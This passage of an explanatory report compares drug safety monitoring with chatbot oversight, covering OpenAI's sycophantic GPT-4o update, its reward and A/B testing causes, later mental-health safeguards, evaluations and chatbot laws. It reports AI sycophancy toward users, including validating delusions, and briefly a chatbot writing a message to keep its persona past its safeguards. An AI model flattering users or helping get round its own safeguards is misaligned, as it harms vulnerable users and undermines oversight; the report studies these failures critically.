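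OpenAI had no quick way to find out how common such conversations were. Its investigators searched chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

That month, the company also published its study with MIT, which found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. The safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea made no progress for months. The study had serious limits, but a break reminder is easy to add and remove, and OpenAI could have shown it in a random half of long sessions to see whether it helped. ChatGPT had such reminders by late August.

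### How flattery passed the tests

OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

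A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can change a model's behaviour. Suppose the company scores each answer for quality and for user approval, and gives approval a weight of *w*:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w) \times \text{quality} + w \times \text{approval}$$

Suppose a model's reward is a weighted average of quality and user approval. If an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66, when approval has a weight of 0.2. The flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.65, when that weight is 0.5. The order switches when the weight passes one third, so a fairly small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns.

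OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving several candidate versions to small groups of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. Someone whose delusion the chatbot praised may click the thumbs-up and return the next day, so harmful answers could score well in both training and testing. An average would also hide a severe effect on a few people. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI later estimated, a test group of 100,000 would include only about 70 of them.

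OpenAI's other checks did not fill this gap. The results of its automated behaviour tests were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI says some of them thought the model felt "slightly off" but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. According to The Times, however, three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion happened outside the formal test, but OpenAI's version makes the problem sound harder to recognise than it was.

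OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call". The decision was understandable at the time, because managers were weighing measurements from many users against the impressions of a few employees. Letting any tester's hunch block an update would also delay many harmless ones. But OpenAI could have delayed HH briefly, without abandoning it, to test for the specific problem staff suspected. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

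### A fast rollback to another flattering model

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising absurd ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

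In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it, but it would do less for a person who spends months convinced he has made a great discovery, because he may be satisfied the whole time.

OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, was much more detailed. Simon Willison, a software developer who had found the first one thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison, 2025). In the second explanation, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good.

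OpenAI went back to a March update, known internally as GG, and told users it was more balanced. But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the version that had embarrassed OpenAI but left another flattering one as the default for hundreds of millions of people. This may help explain why people kept reporting harms that began after April, although it doesn't show that GG caused them.

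The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Reporters were looking for such cases, so the number doesn't measure how often they occur.

### Tighter limits, then looser ones

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI that month. On 26 August, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded the company to share its plans sooner than intended. OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might give a helpline number when a user first mentioned suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later.

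OpenAI promised parental controls and better links to emergency help. It also planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which answer more slowly but follow safety rules more reliably. On 3 October, it updated GPT-5 to handle distressed users better.

Eleven days later Altman announced that OpenAI would relax most of ChatGPT's restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults in December. He said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems, but that it had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

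Altman was right that restrictions have drawbacks, mostly for people who are in no danger. But he announced the change on 14 October, 13 days before OpenAI published evidence that the new safeguards worked, so nobody outside the company could judge at the time whether it had fixed enough to justify the change.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to loosen the limits. In the same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement" and that people return because the product is useful. Most users surely do return for that reason, but the number who return is the same measure on which HH had done well.

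### What OpenAI's results measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compared the October version of GPT-5 with the August version in automated tests and with GPT-4o in evaluations by clinicians.

| Type of conversation | Failures in automated tests, August | Failures in automated tests, October | Undesired answers, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
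| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% | 8% | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 42% fewer |

ChatGPT fails much less often in ordinary use than in OpenAI's tests, which deliberately used difficult conversations. The company estimated that unsatisfactory answers in real conversations had fallen by 65% for the first two types and about 80% for emotional reliance.

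The automated tests show a much larger improvement than the clinicians saw. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8% in the automated tests, a reduction of 89%, compared with the clinicians' 39%. The gap is more surprising because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI says the August version was already better than GPT-4o, so the clinicians should have seen the larger improvement.

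One possible reason is that OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to track its performance. The model may have learned to produce whatever raises its automated score, including some things that clinicians care less about. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of answers, and random disagreement would make a real improvement look smaller. The two groups of tests also used different conversations.

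In October, Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

None of these tests measured whether users were healthier. *Moral hazard*, an opinion article in DT Next, also complained that OpenAI had published the number of users with signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking without earlier figures to compare it with, and called for regular reports, perhaps quarterly. Such reports would reveal trends only if OpenAI kept its definitions constant, and the company has warned that its methods may change too much to allow comparisons over time.

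OpenAI said it would test all future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. According to its technical report, it created these tests for the October update, so it released the August model without them. The company did not give a minimum score for release. Without one, a bad result does not oblige anyone to stop a launch.

### Adult content and trusted contacts

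OpenAI delayed its erotic "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Its wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's age-checking system also misidentified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would misidentify about 12 million minors.

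OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). This is the best example of OpenAI holding back a feature before it could hurt anyone. Holding it back also gave competitors an advantage, since Elon Musk's xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, 2025). But OpenAI had announced a launch date before doing the research, and outsiders can't tell how much the advisers' objections mattered compared with those of investors.

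In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a way for ChatGPT to alert someone close to a user in crisis (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message that leaves out what the user wrote.

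Human review should prevent many false alarms, but it needs enough staff. If 1% of the 1.2 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent had nominated a contact, and the software referred each user once, staff would have 12,000 cases a week, or about 70 an hour. OpenAI aims to review each case within an hour. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that could not keep up with disturbing messages. OpenAI could show whether it has solved this problem by publishing how many alerts it sends and how long they take.

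A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described short "safety summaries", which let the chatbot consider warning signs from a user's earlier chats. The company reported that safe answers in difficult suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across separate conversations. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell how many unsafe answers remain. The share of safe answers could have risen from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

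OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. This was a sensible way to test whether false alarms make answers worse, but a fuller test would look separately at users the system had wrongly marked as at risk, because they are too few to affect the average.

### An outside test of the teenage version

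In January 2026 OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages from their behaviour and automatically give minors stronger protections. In August it added more protections and parental controls (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in the weeks before the launch and repeated the same prompts afterwards. It published the results in October in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The new version refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most serious harms. The testers registered some accounts as adults and told ChatGPT they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but OpenAI's system never moved those accounts to the teenage version.

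The most widely reported finding was that 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders produced only two alerts to parents. The system did not necessarily fail 448 times, because one alert could reasonably cover a whole conversation. Psychiatrists had also judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but a prompt can warrant one without warranting an alert to a parent. More worryingly, over a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account produced no alerts, even during conversations of up to an hour.

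OpenAI disputed the findings. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company said that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking a parent's account can take several hours because OpenAI checks identities. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That doesn't fully rule out OpenAI's explanation, since "several hours" could be longer than three.

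The only accounts that produced alerts had a history of weeks of sensitive conversations. If the system relies on a user's history, it will probably frighten fewer parents over a single dark joke, but it will also miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis. Repeating the test on accounts linked for a week, some with a troubled history and some without, would show whether alerts depend on that history.

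OpenAI has made some outside checking easier. In September 2026, shortly before the institute published its results, the company released MentalHealthBench, an open test built with more than 80 mental health experts that covers everyday problems as well as emergencies (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It also published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026).

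### Who can stop a release?

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over personality problems, but it did not name anyone with the authority to do so. It wrote only that "we" had decided to release the April update. The Times reports that Turley oversaw the update, and he was also responsible for getting people to return to ChatGPT. A tester who thinks a model is harmful has little power if someone whose success depends on usage makes the final decision.

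OpenAI also hasn't explained how many complaints, or what kind, would lead it to withdraw a model. A fixed number might be a poor rule because complaints rise with publicity. The company could instead commit to investigating any cluster of similar reports within a set time and recording its decision, much as European drug regulators do.

This criticism doesn't show that OpenAI has behaved worse than its competitors. Anthropic had a sycophancy test three years earlier, but having a test doesn't mean it would delay a profitable model because of the result. Character.AI took a more drastic step than OpenAI when it stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, though only after families had sued.

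### Is quick correction enough?

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it withdrew a bad update within days, while the FDA took seven years to remove its boxed warning from varenicline. If a company can undo its mistakes that quickly, it can justify both releasing products on weaker evidence of safety and trying safeguards that may prove unnecessary.

The April rollback was fast partly because healthy users found the flattery ridiculous and posted examples of it. A person who is becoming delusional is less likely to complain, and his family may not discover the conversations for months. The March emails had already contained hints of this less visible problem, yet a flattering model remained the default until August. Quick correction therefore works less well for faults that seriously harm a few people than for faults that annoy many.

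Critics say that companies act only under pressure. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) says that headlines and lawsuits have pushed companies to update their models, citing OpenAI's response to the Raine case. The timing of companies' actions often fits this criticism. OpenAI brought forward its August announcement, which included early ideas for trusted contacts, because of recent cases. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that the trusted contacts feature would arrive soon and also discussed the lawsuits against the company.

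But some of the work began earlier. OpenAI started its study with MIT in 2024, and its head of safety systems gave employees a presentation on protecting vulnerable users in June 2025, two months before Raine's parents sued. GPT-5, launched in August, was less sycophantic, and a change like that takes time to develop. Publicity may have affected how urgently OpenAI treated this work more than whether it did the work.

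The lawsuits could help settle the question. A California court has combined several of the mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and the lawyers may obtain dated messages and test results. The critics' account would be weaker if these show that managers approved the August safeguards before they knew about the Raine case, and much stronger if they show that staff had proposed the same measures months earlier and managers had rejected them until the lawsuit.

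## How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

Signals of harm appear in similar ways for drugs and chatbots. Both reach far more people than took part in any test before release, and both attract people who are already unwell. The comparison is weaker for what happens after someone acts on a signal. A drug is a fixed chemical that patients usually get through a doctor, while a chatbot is software that its developer can change overnight and that people use alone. These differences strengthen the case for quick changes to the product and weaken the case for prominent public warnings.

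Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, describe a workshop where participants argued that medical AI, like drugs, should go through phased testing and then monitoring after release. Most companion chatbots have skipped the phased testing. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) notes that companies released most of them without clinical validation or regulatory oversight.

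| Feature | Medicine | Chatbot | Case for acting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the product | The molecule stays the same | The developer can change it within hours, and change it back | Stronger |
| Growth in use | Usually years | Weeks, or days for an update | Stronger |
| Evidence of benefit | Trials before sale | Little for most uses | Stronger for emotional uses |
| Evidence about use | Scattered among doctors and patients | Mostly in the developer's own records | Stronger for the developer |
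| Life of a version | Often decades | Often months | Weaker |
| Dose, diagnosis and outcome | Mostly agreed | Not agreed | Slightly weaker |
| Range of uses | A few conditions | Almost anything | Weaker for safeguards that affect everyone |
| Who interprets a warning | Usually a doctor | The user | Weaker for public warnings |

### A product that can change overnight

Because Merck could not remove rofecoxib's effect on the heart, it could only warn people, restrict the drug or stop selling it. OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's flattery in one night, and it could have reversed that change just as quickly. This makes acting on a false alarm much less damaging, provided someone checks whether the change was needed. But restoring the software doesn't undo all the harm, since Replika's users had already spent weeks grieving by the time they got their old companions back.

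Waiting also exposes more people to possible harm when use grows quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI, and about 800 million that October. At that rate, it gained as many users every seven weeks as rofecoxib had in five years. A new version spreads even faster. The flattering update, for example, reached everyone in two days.

Frequent updates can also make a signal outdated. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a year-long study would have covered several different products. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, the main model in Moore and colleagues' chat logs, from ChatGPT the month before they published.

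Developers should therefore check that a fault still exists before they fix it. They shouldn't wait for a full study, though, because they will often have replaced the model before the study ends. A quicker check is to run the conversations that users complained about through the current model. If it still endorses the delusion, the old signal applies to the new version. If it doesn't, the fault may still exist, because a real user would have responded to the new answers and the conversation might have gone wrong later.

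### What users would lose

Regulators considering a drug warning usually have trials that show what the drug does for patients. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* points out that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific, testable claims, and that clear evidence of AI's benefits is lacking. An early restriction would therefore take away few proven benefits.

That argument is too broad for chatbots as a whole, because some of their uses, such as translating a letter, are clearly beneficial without a trial. It is more persuasive for emotional support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions that were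 more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions made people more attached, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

A developer could probably make a chatbot less affectionate without making most users worse off. But the participants represented the general population and their conversations were short, so the trial can't show what a very isolated person would lose.

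### No agreed dose or diagnosis

The same experiment shows why it is hard to define a dose. Kirk and colleagues used a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activity, to set how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, on a scale from −1 to +1. People became most attached to moderately affectionate versions. Halving the dose of a drug normally weakens its effect, but a company that toned down an extremely affectionate companion might make its users more attached. Dose could also be measured in other ways, such as hours of use or the length of each conversation.

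Researchers haven't agreed on what to count as a case either. Au Yeung and colleagues note that people may use "AI psychosis" for mania without psychosis, or for emotional dependence. Two companies could therefore report very different rates of harm from identical conversations. This is a better reason to distrust precise rates than to delay action. The antidepressant trials also lacked common definitions, and when the Columbia panel supplied them, the estimated risk barely changed.

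The variety of uses is a bigger problem. By OpenAI's estimate, 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A change to the default model therefore reaches

$$\frac{99.85}{0.15} \approx 666$$

people without those signs for each person who has them. Even a small inconvenience adds up across so many people. This favours safeguards that appear only in relevant conversations, despite the mistakes that automatic detectors make.

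### The missing prescriber

American law generally expects a doctor to interpret drug warnings for patients. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns doctors has met its duty to warn patients. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that this protection does not apply when a chatbot advises people directly, because no clinician stands between the developer and the user.

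Doctors distinguished between drugs when they applied the 2003 British advice on antidepressants. Wijlaars, Nazareth and Petersen (2012) studied the records of 1.5 million British children in *Trends in Depression and Antidepressant Prescribing in Children and Adolescents*. Prescriptions fell for the SSRIs the regulator had advised against but held steady for fluoxetine, which it still accepted. *Antidepressant prescribing in Irish children* found that fluoxetine use even rose between 2002 and 2011.

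But having a prescriber doesn't guarantee good care. British doctors began recording fewer diagnoses of depression and more symptoms, which may mean they were avoiding the diagnosis. *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* reports that fewer than 5% of young patients in the United States received the recommended monitoring for suicidal thoughts, both before and after the boxed warning.

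Chatbot users have to interpret a warning themselves, and a person who is becoming delusional is badly placed to judge whether a warning about delusions applies to them. They may even ask the chatbot. In the study by Moore and colleagues, one participant asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the participant pasted it into several conversations. A sycophantic chatbot might also explain away a warning if asked.

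Warnings are also hard to word. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* says that developers may struggle to disclose an AI product's failures without overstating the risk or making the product less useful. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) suggests showing a warning only when a user writes about serious distress. The chatbot would say that it isn't a licensed therapist and link to confidential crisis support. This would avoid alarming everyone else, but it wouldn't provide a person who could ask a follow-up question.

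### Could a warning drive people away from chatbots?

Critics of the antidepressant warning say it reduced treatment by alarming parents and making doctors fear lawsuits. People don't need a prescription to use a chatbot, so fear of lawsuits would mainly affect developers. In May 2025, a federal court ruled in the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother that a chatbot can count as a product in design-defect claims. The case settled before any appeal, so the law is still unclear.

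Developers who fear liability could stop conversations about suicide faster and more completely than doctors cut back on antidepressants. Doctors decided separately, and many kept prescribing, whereas a company could end these conversations for all its users in a day.

Public alarm is another possible cause. In Ireland, paroxetine prescriptions began to fall in 2002, before the official warning, and the Irish study suggests media coverage may have been responsible. Critics of the boxed warning write in HowStuffWorks that patients and parents can also see such warnings on television, online and in news stories, without a doctor's explanation.

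So far, though, frightening news about chatbots doesn't seem to have driven many people away, since RAND found more young people asking them for mental health advice than a year earlier. Use could still have fallen in a smaller group, such as teenagers whose parents took the news seriously.

It is also unclear whether people who stopped using chatbots would find better care. Researchers disagree about whether this happened with antidepressants. Spielmans and colleagues cite evidence that psychotherapy increased among newly diagnosed young people, while Goodman and Storch cite one study that found no significant change and another that found greater use of antipsychotics and benzodiazepines (a type of sedative). *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* describes two patients with major depression whose refusal of medication may have increased their risk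 of suicidal behaviour, but two cases can't show how often this happened.

If a developer restricted its chatbot, few users would quickly find a therapist, because mental health services are already stretched, but many could open a different chatbot in about a minute. Patients can't replace a prescription drug so easily. The effect of restricting one chatbot therefore depends heavily on how safe its competitors are.

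### Developers hold most of the evidence

A drug company often learns what happened to a patient only if somebody reports it, whereas a chatbot developer may have the whole conversation, with dates. The developer can also give a new safeguard to a random half of its users and compare the two groups' conversations within days. It therefore has less excuse than a drug company for leaving a signal unexamined.

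However, conversations rarely show what happened to the user afterwards. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) warns that people who don't mention a psychological symptom may still have it. A user who stops writing may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or died.

Short experiments can mislead as well. In the first session of the British trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. A company that tested these versions for a few days would have overestimated how much people liked the relationship-seeking ones.

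Outside researchers have much less data. Moore and colleagues advertised for chat logs for about five months and got 19 usable participants. No surveillance data were available to Morrin and colleagues, so they relied on accounts from people who had chosen to report harm. Outsiders can run trials on openly available models, as Kirk and colleagues did with Meta's Llama, but they can't learn from those trials what happens to ChatGPT's heaviest users.

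AI companies may also be becoming more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and how people use the models was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall reflects a harder test, with 55 new criteria out of 100, and a partly different set of companies. But some companies also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

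Drug data aren't fully open either, as Khan found when he asked for the FDA's antidepressant data. But the FDA had obtained the companies' records and analysed them itself, and AI Now notes that the agency's conclusions sometimes differ from the industry's. Chatbot users mostly have to trust the developer's own analysis.

Drug companies and chatbot developers both have a financial reason to play down harm, but drug companies must report suspected side effects. A developer that searches its logs for suicidal users creates evidence that could be used against it in court, so it may prefer not to look. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) accused chatbot companies of failing to monitor harms systematically. OpenAI published its weekly estimates about two weeks later, so the accusation no longer fully applies to it, but the company still chose what to count and publish.

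Giving outsiders more access would put users' privacy at risk. People in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had told chatbots about their diagnoses, trauma and finances. One said that anyone who logged in could see "all of my deepest fears and insecurities". The US law that protects medical records doesn't cover these conversations, and courts can demand them.

Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on harms and to publish their safety experiments whatever the results. Companies could publish the overall results of experiments without revealing anyone's conversations, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold those results. If a developer could settle a question with its own data but chooses not to, the remaining uncertainty shouldn't count as a reason to wait.

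### Social media and product recalls

Social media is a closer comparison in some ways. Warnings about it also go straight to users and parents, and companies earn more when people stay longer. Hudon notes in Open Forum that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design features that had harmed a user's mental health. The drug comparison helps little with this kind of design, because a pill doesn't adapt to keep a patient taking it.

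But Au Yeung and colleagues point out that influence runs mostly one way between a social media feed and its user, while a chatbot and its user influence each other with every message. A chatbot can help someone develop a new conspiracy theory, which nobody else may see until a relative finds the conversation, whereas a theory that appears in a feed can be one that thousands of others have seen.

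Product recalls are a better model for correcting a specific fault, and OpenAI's withdrawal of its April update closely resembled one. The FDA's rules for medical devices show how a regulator could order such corrections. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the agency can recall a device or require changes to it, and has a procedure for devices that change after they go on sale. But the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports about devices already on the market, so this approach wouldn't close the information gap. Recalls also can't reach models that people have downloaded to their own computers.

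A recall works best when tests can reproduce the fault, for example when a chatbot repeatedly gives dangerous answers to the same scripted messages. The drug comparison is more useful when each answer looks harmless and the only sign of trouble is that users become ill more often than similar people who don't use the chatbot.

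## What do regulators and laws require once signs of harm appear?

Most American chatbot laws in force in December 2026 deal with a single user in crisis. They require much less of a company that receives reports suggesting its product is harming people. A drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 days of learning about it, but no American law seems to require the equivalent from makers of general-purpose chatbots. California's SB 53 does require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but it is aimed at catastrophes such as losing control of a model. European Union law comes closest to the drug-reporting rule.

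The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures in 2026, of which 16 became law. Several important duties have not yet taken effect.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | New York's crisis protocols and reminders for AI companions |
| 1 January 2026 | California's crisis protocols (SB 243) |
| 2 August 2026 | European Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose AI |
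| 1 July 2027 | California's annual reports on crisis referrals, and most of its new protections for children |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for California's public complaint system |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first child safety audits of existing chatbots in California |

### Crisis protocols and referral counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243) covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law*, an American law firm's analysis, that the definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, because it depends on what a chatbot can do.

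Under SB 243, a company can't offer a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users in crisis to help, such as a hotline or text line. The company must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. New York requires a similar crisis protocol, and users of all ages must be reminded at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. Researchers doubt that such reminders make users less attached.

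In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a more demanding response in draft rules on human-like AI services. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. After two hours of continuous use, the service would also have to remind the user to take a break.

From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. The office will publish the data, but the number will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts, and one company's software recognises 9,000 of them while the other's recognises 3,000. If each recognised user gets one referral, the first company will report three times as many referrals, and a careless reader may conclude that its chatbot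 is three times as dangerous.

Under SB 243, companies also count referrals instead of people, so one user who receives the helpline number ten times adds ten to the total. They don't have to report how many users they have, whether anyone contacted the helpline, or how many users later died or went to hospital. The reports would be much more useful if they included the number of users and the number of different people referred, and this wouldn't reveal anyone's identity.

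### What Adam's Law adds for children

SB 243's extra protections for minors applied only when a company knew that a user was under 18. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* notes that the law did not specify how a company should determine a user's age. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a stricter law named after Adam Raine. The California State Senate reports that it passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. OpenAI supported the law.

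Companies will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The default settings will limit a child to an hour of chat at a time and two hours a day, and will turn off push notifications and memory between conversations. Only a parent will be able to change these settings. Companies will also have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

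Lecher (2026) writes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is less strict. When a company finds a "credible and imminent threat", it can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, only after it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. It must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

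The choice may protect some children, since a parent can be the reason a child is in danger. But it also means a family could link accounts, expect an alert and never receive one, even though the company obeyed the law.

Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's rules for minors, including break reminders every three hours. The repeal appears to take effect with the law on 1 January 2027, but the replacement rules don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, Californian companies will have no state duty to remind minors to take breaks, unless another law covers the gap. Most will probably keep the reminders they have already built, and the crisis protocol for all users stays in force.

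A company can avoid most of the new duties by excluding minors, as Character.AI did when it barred them from open-ended chat. That may be the cheapest choice for a small company, but nobody knows how losing access affects teenagers.

Companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed one, including the risk of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". Courts may read this phrase in different ways, but it fits poorly with the evidence on AI-associated delusions. The people at greatest risk may be those who are already unwell, so a company could find that a typical child is safe and miss the children most likely to be hurt.

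Independent auditors will check compliance every two years, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. These probably include the makers of most dedicated companion apps. The full audit reports will be confidential, but companies must publish summaries.

### Europe's deadlines for reporting mental harm

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software that screens job applicants but usually not ordinary chatbots. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

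The Act defines a serious incident partly as "serious harm to a person's health", without saying whether this includes mental health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says it can include a "serious psychological disease", meaning one that impairs significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. A condition that requires hospital treatment can also count. A psychotic episode would often qualify, but a few days of sadness after losing a companion would not.

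The Act's other reporting duty matters more for ChatGPT and its competitors, because it covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how companies can comply, and it explicitly includes serious harm to mental health. Under the Code, companies have 15 days to report such harm after learning that their model was involved, or 10 days if someone died. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the problem.

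The code sets a fairly low standard of proof. A company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. The draft guidance on high-risk systems describes causation more strictly, saying that the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the fault. But it also accepts a likely causal link, so the two standards may be closer in practice than they look.

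A company that signs the code must review media reports, social media posts, research and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems. It must also describe the outputs that led to an incident and any related near misses.

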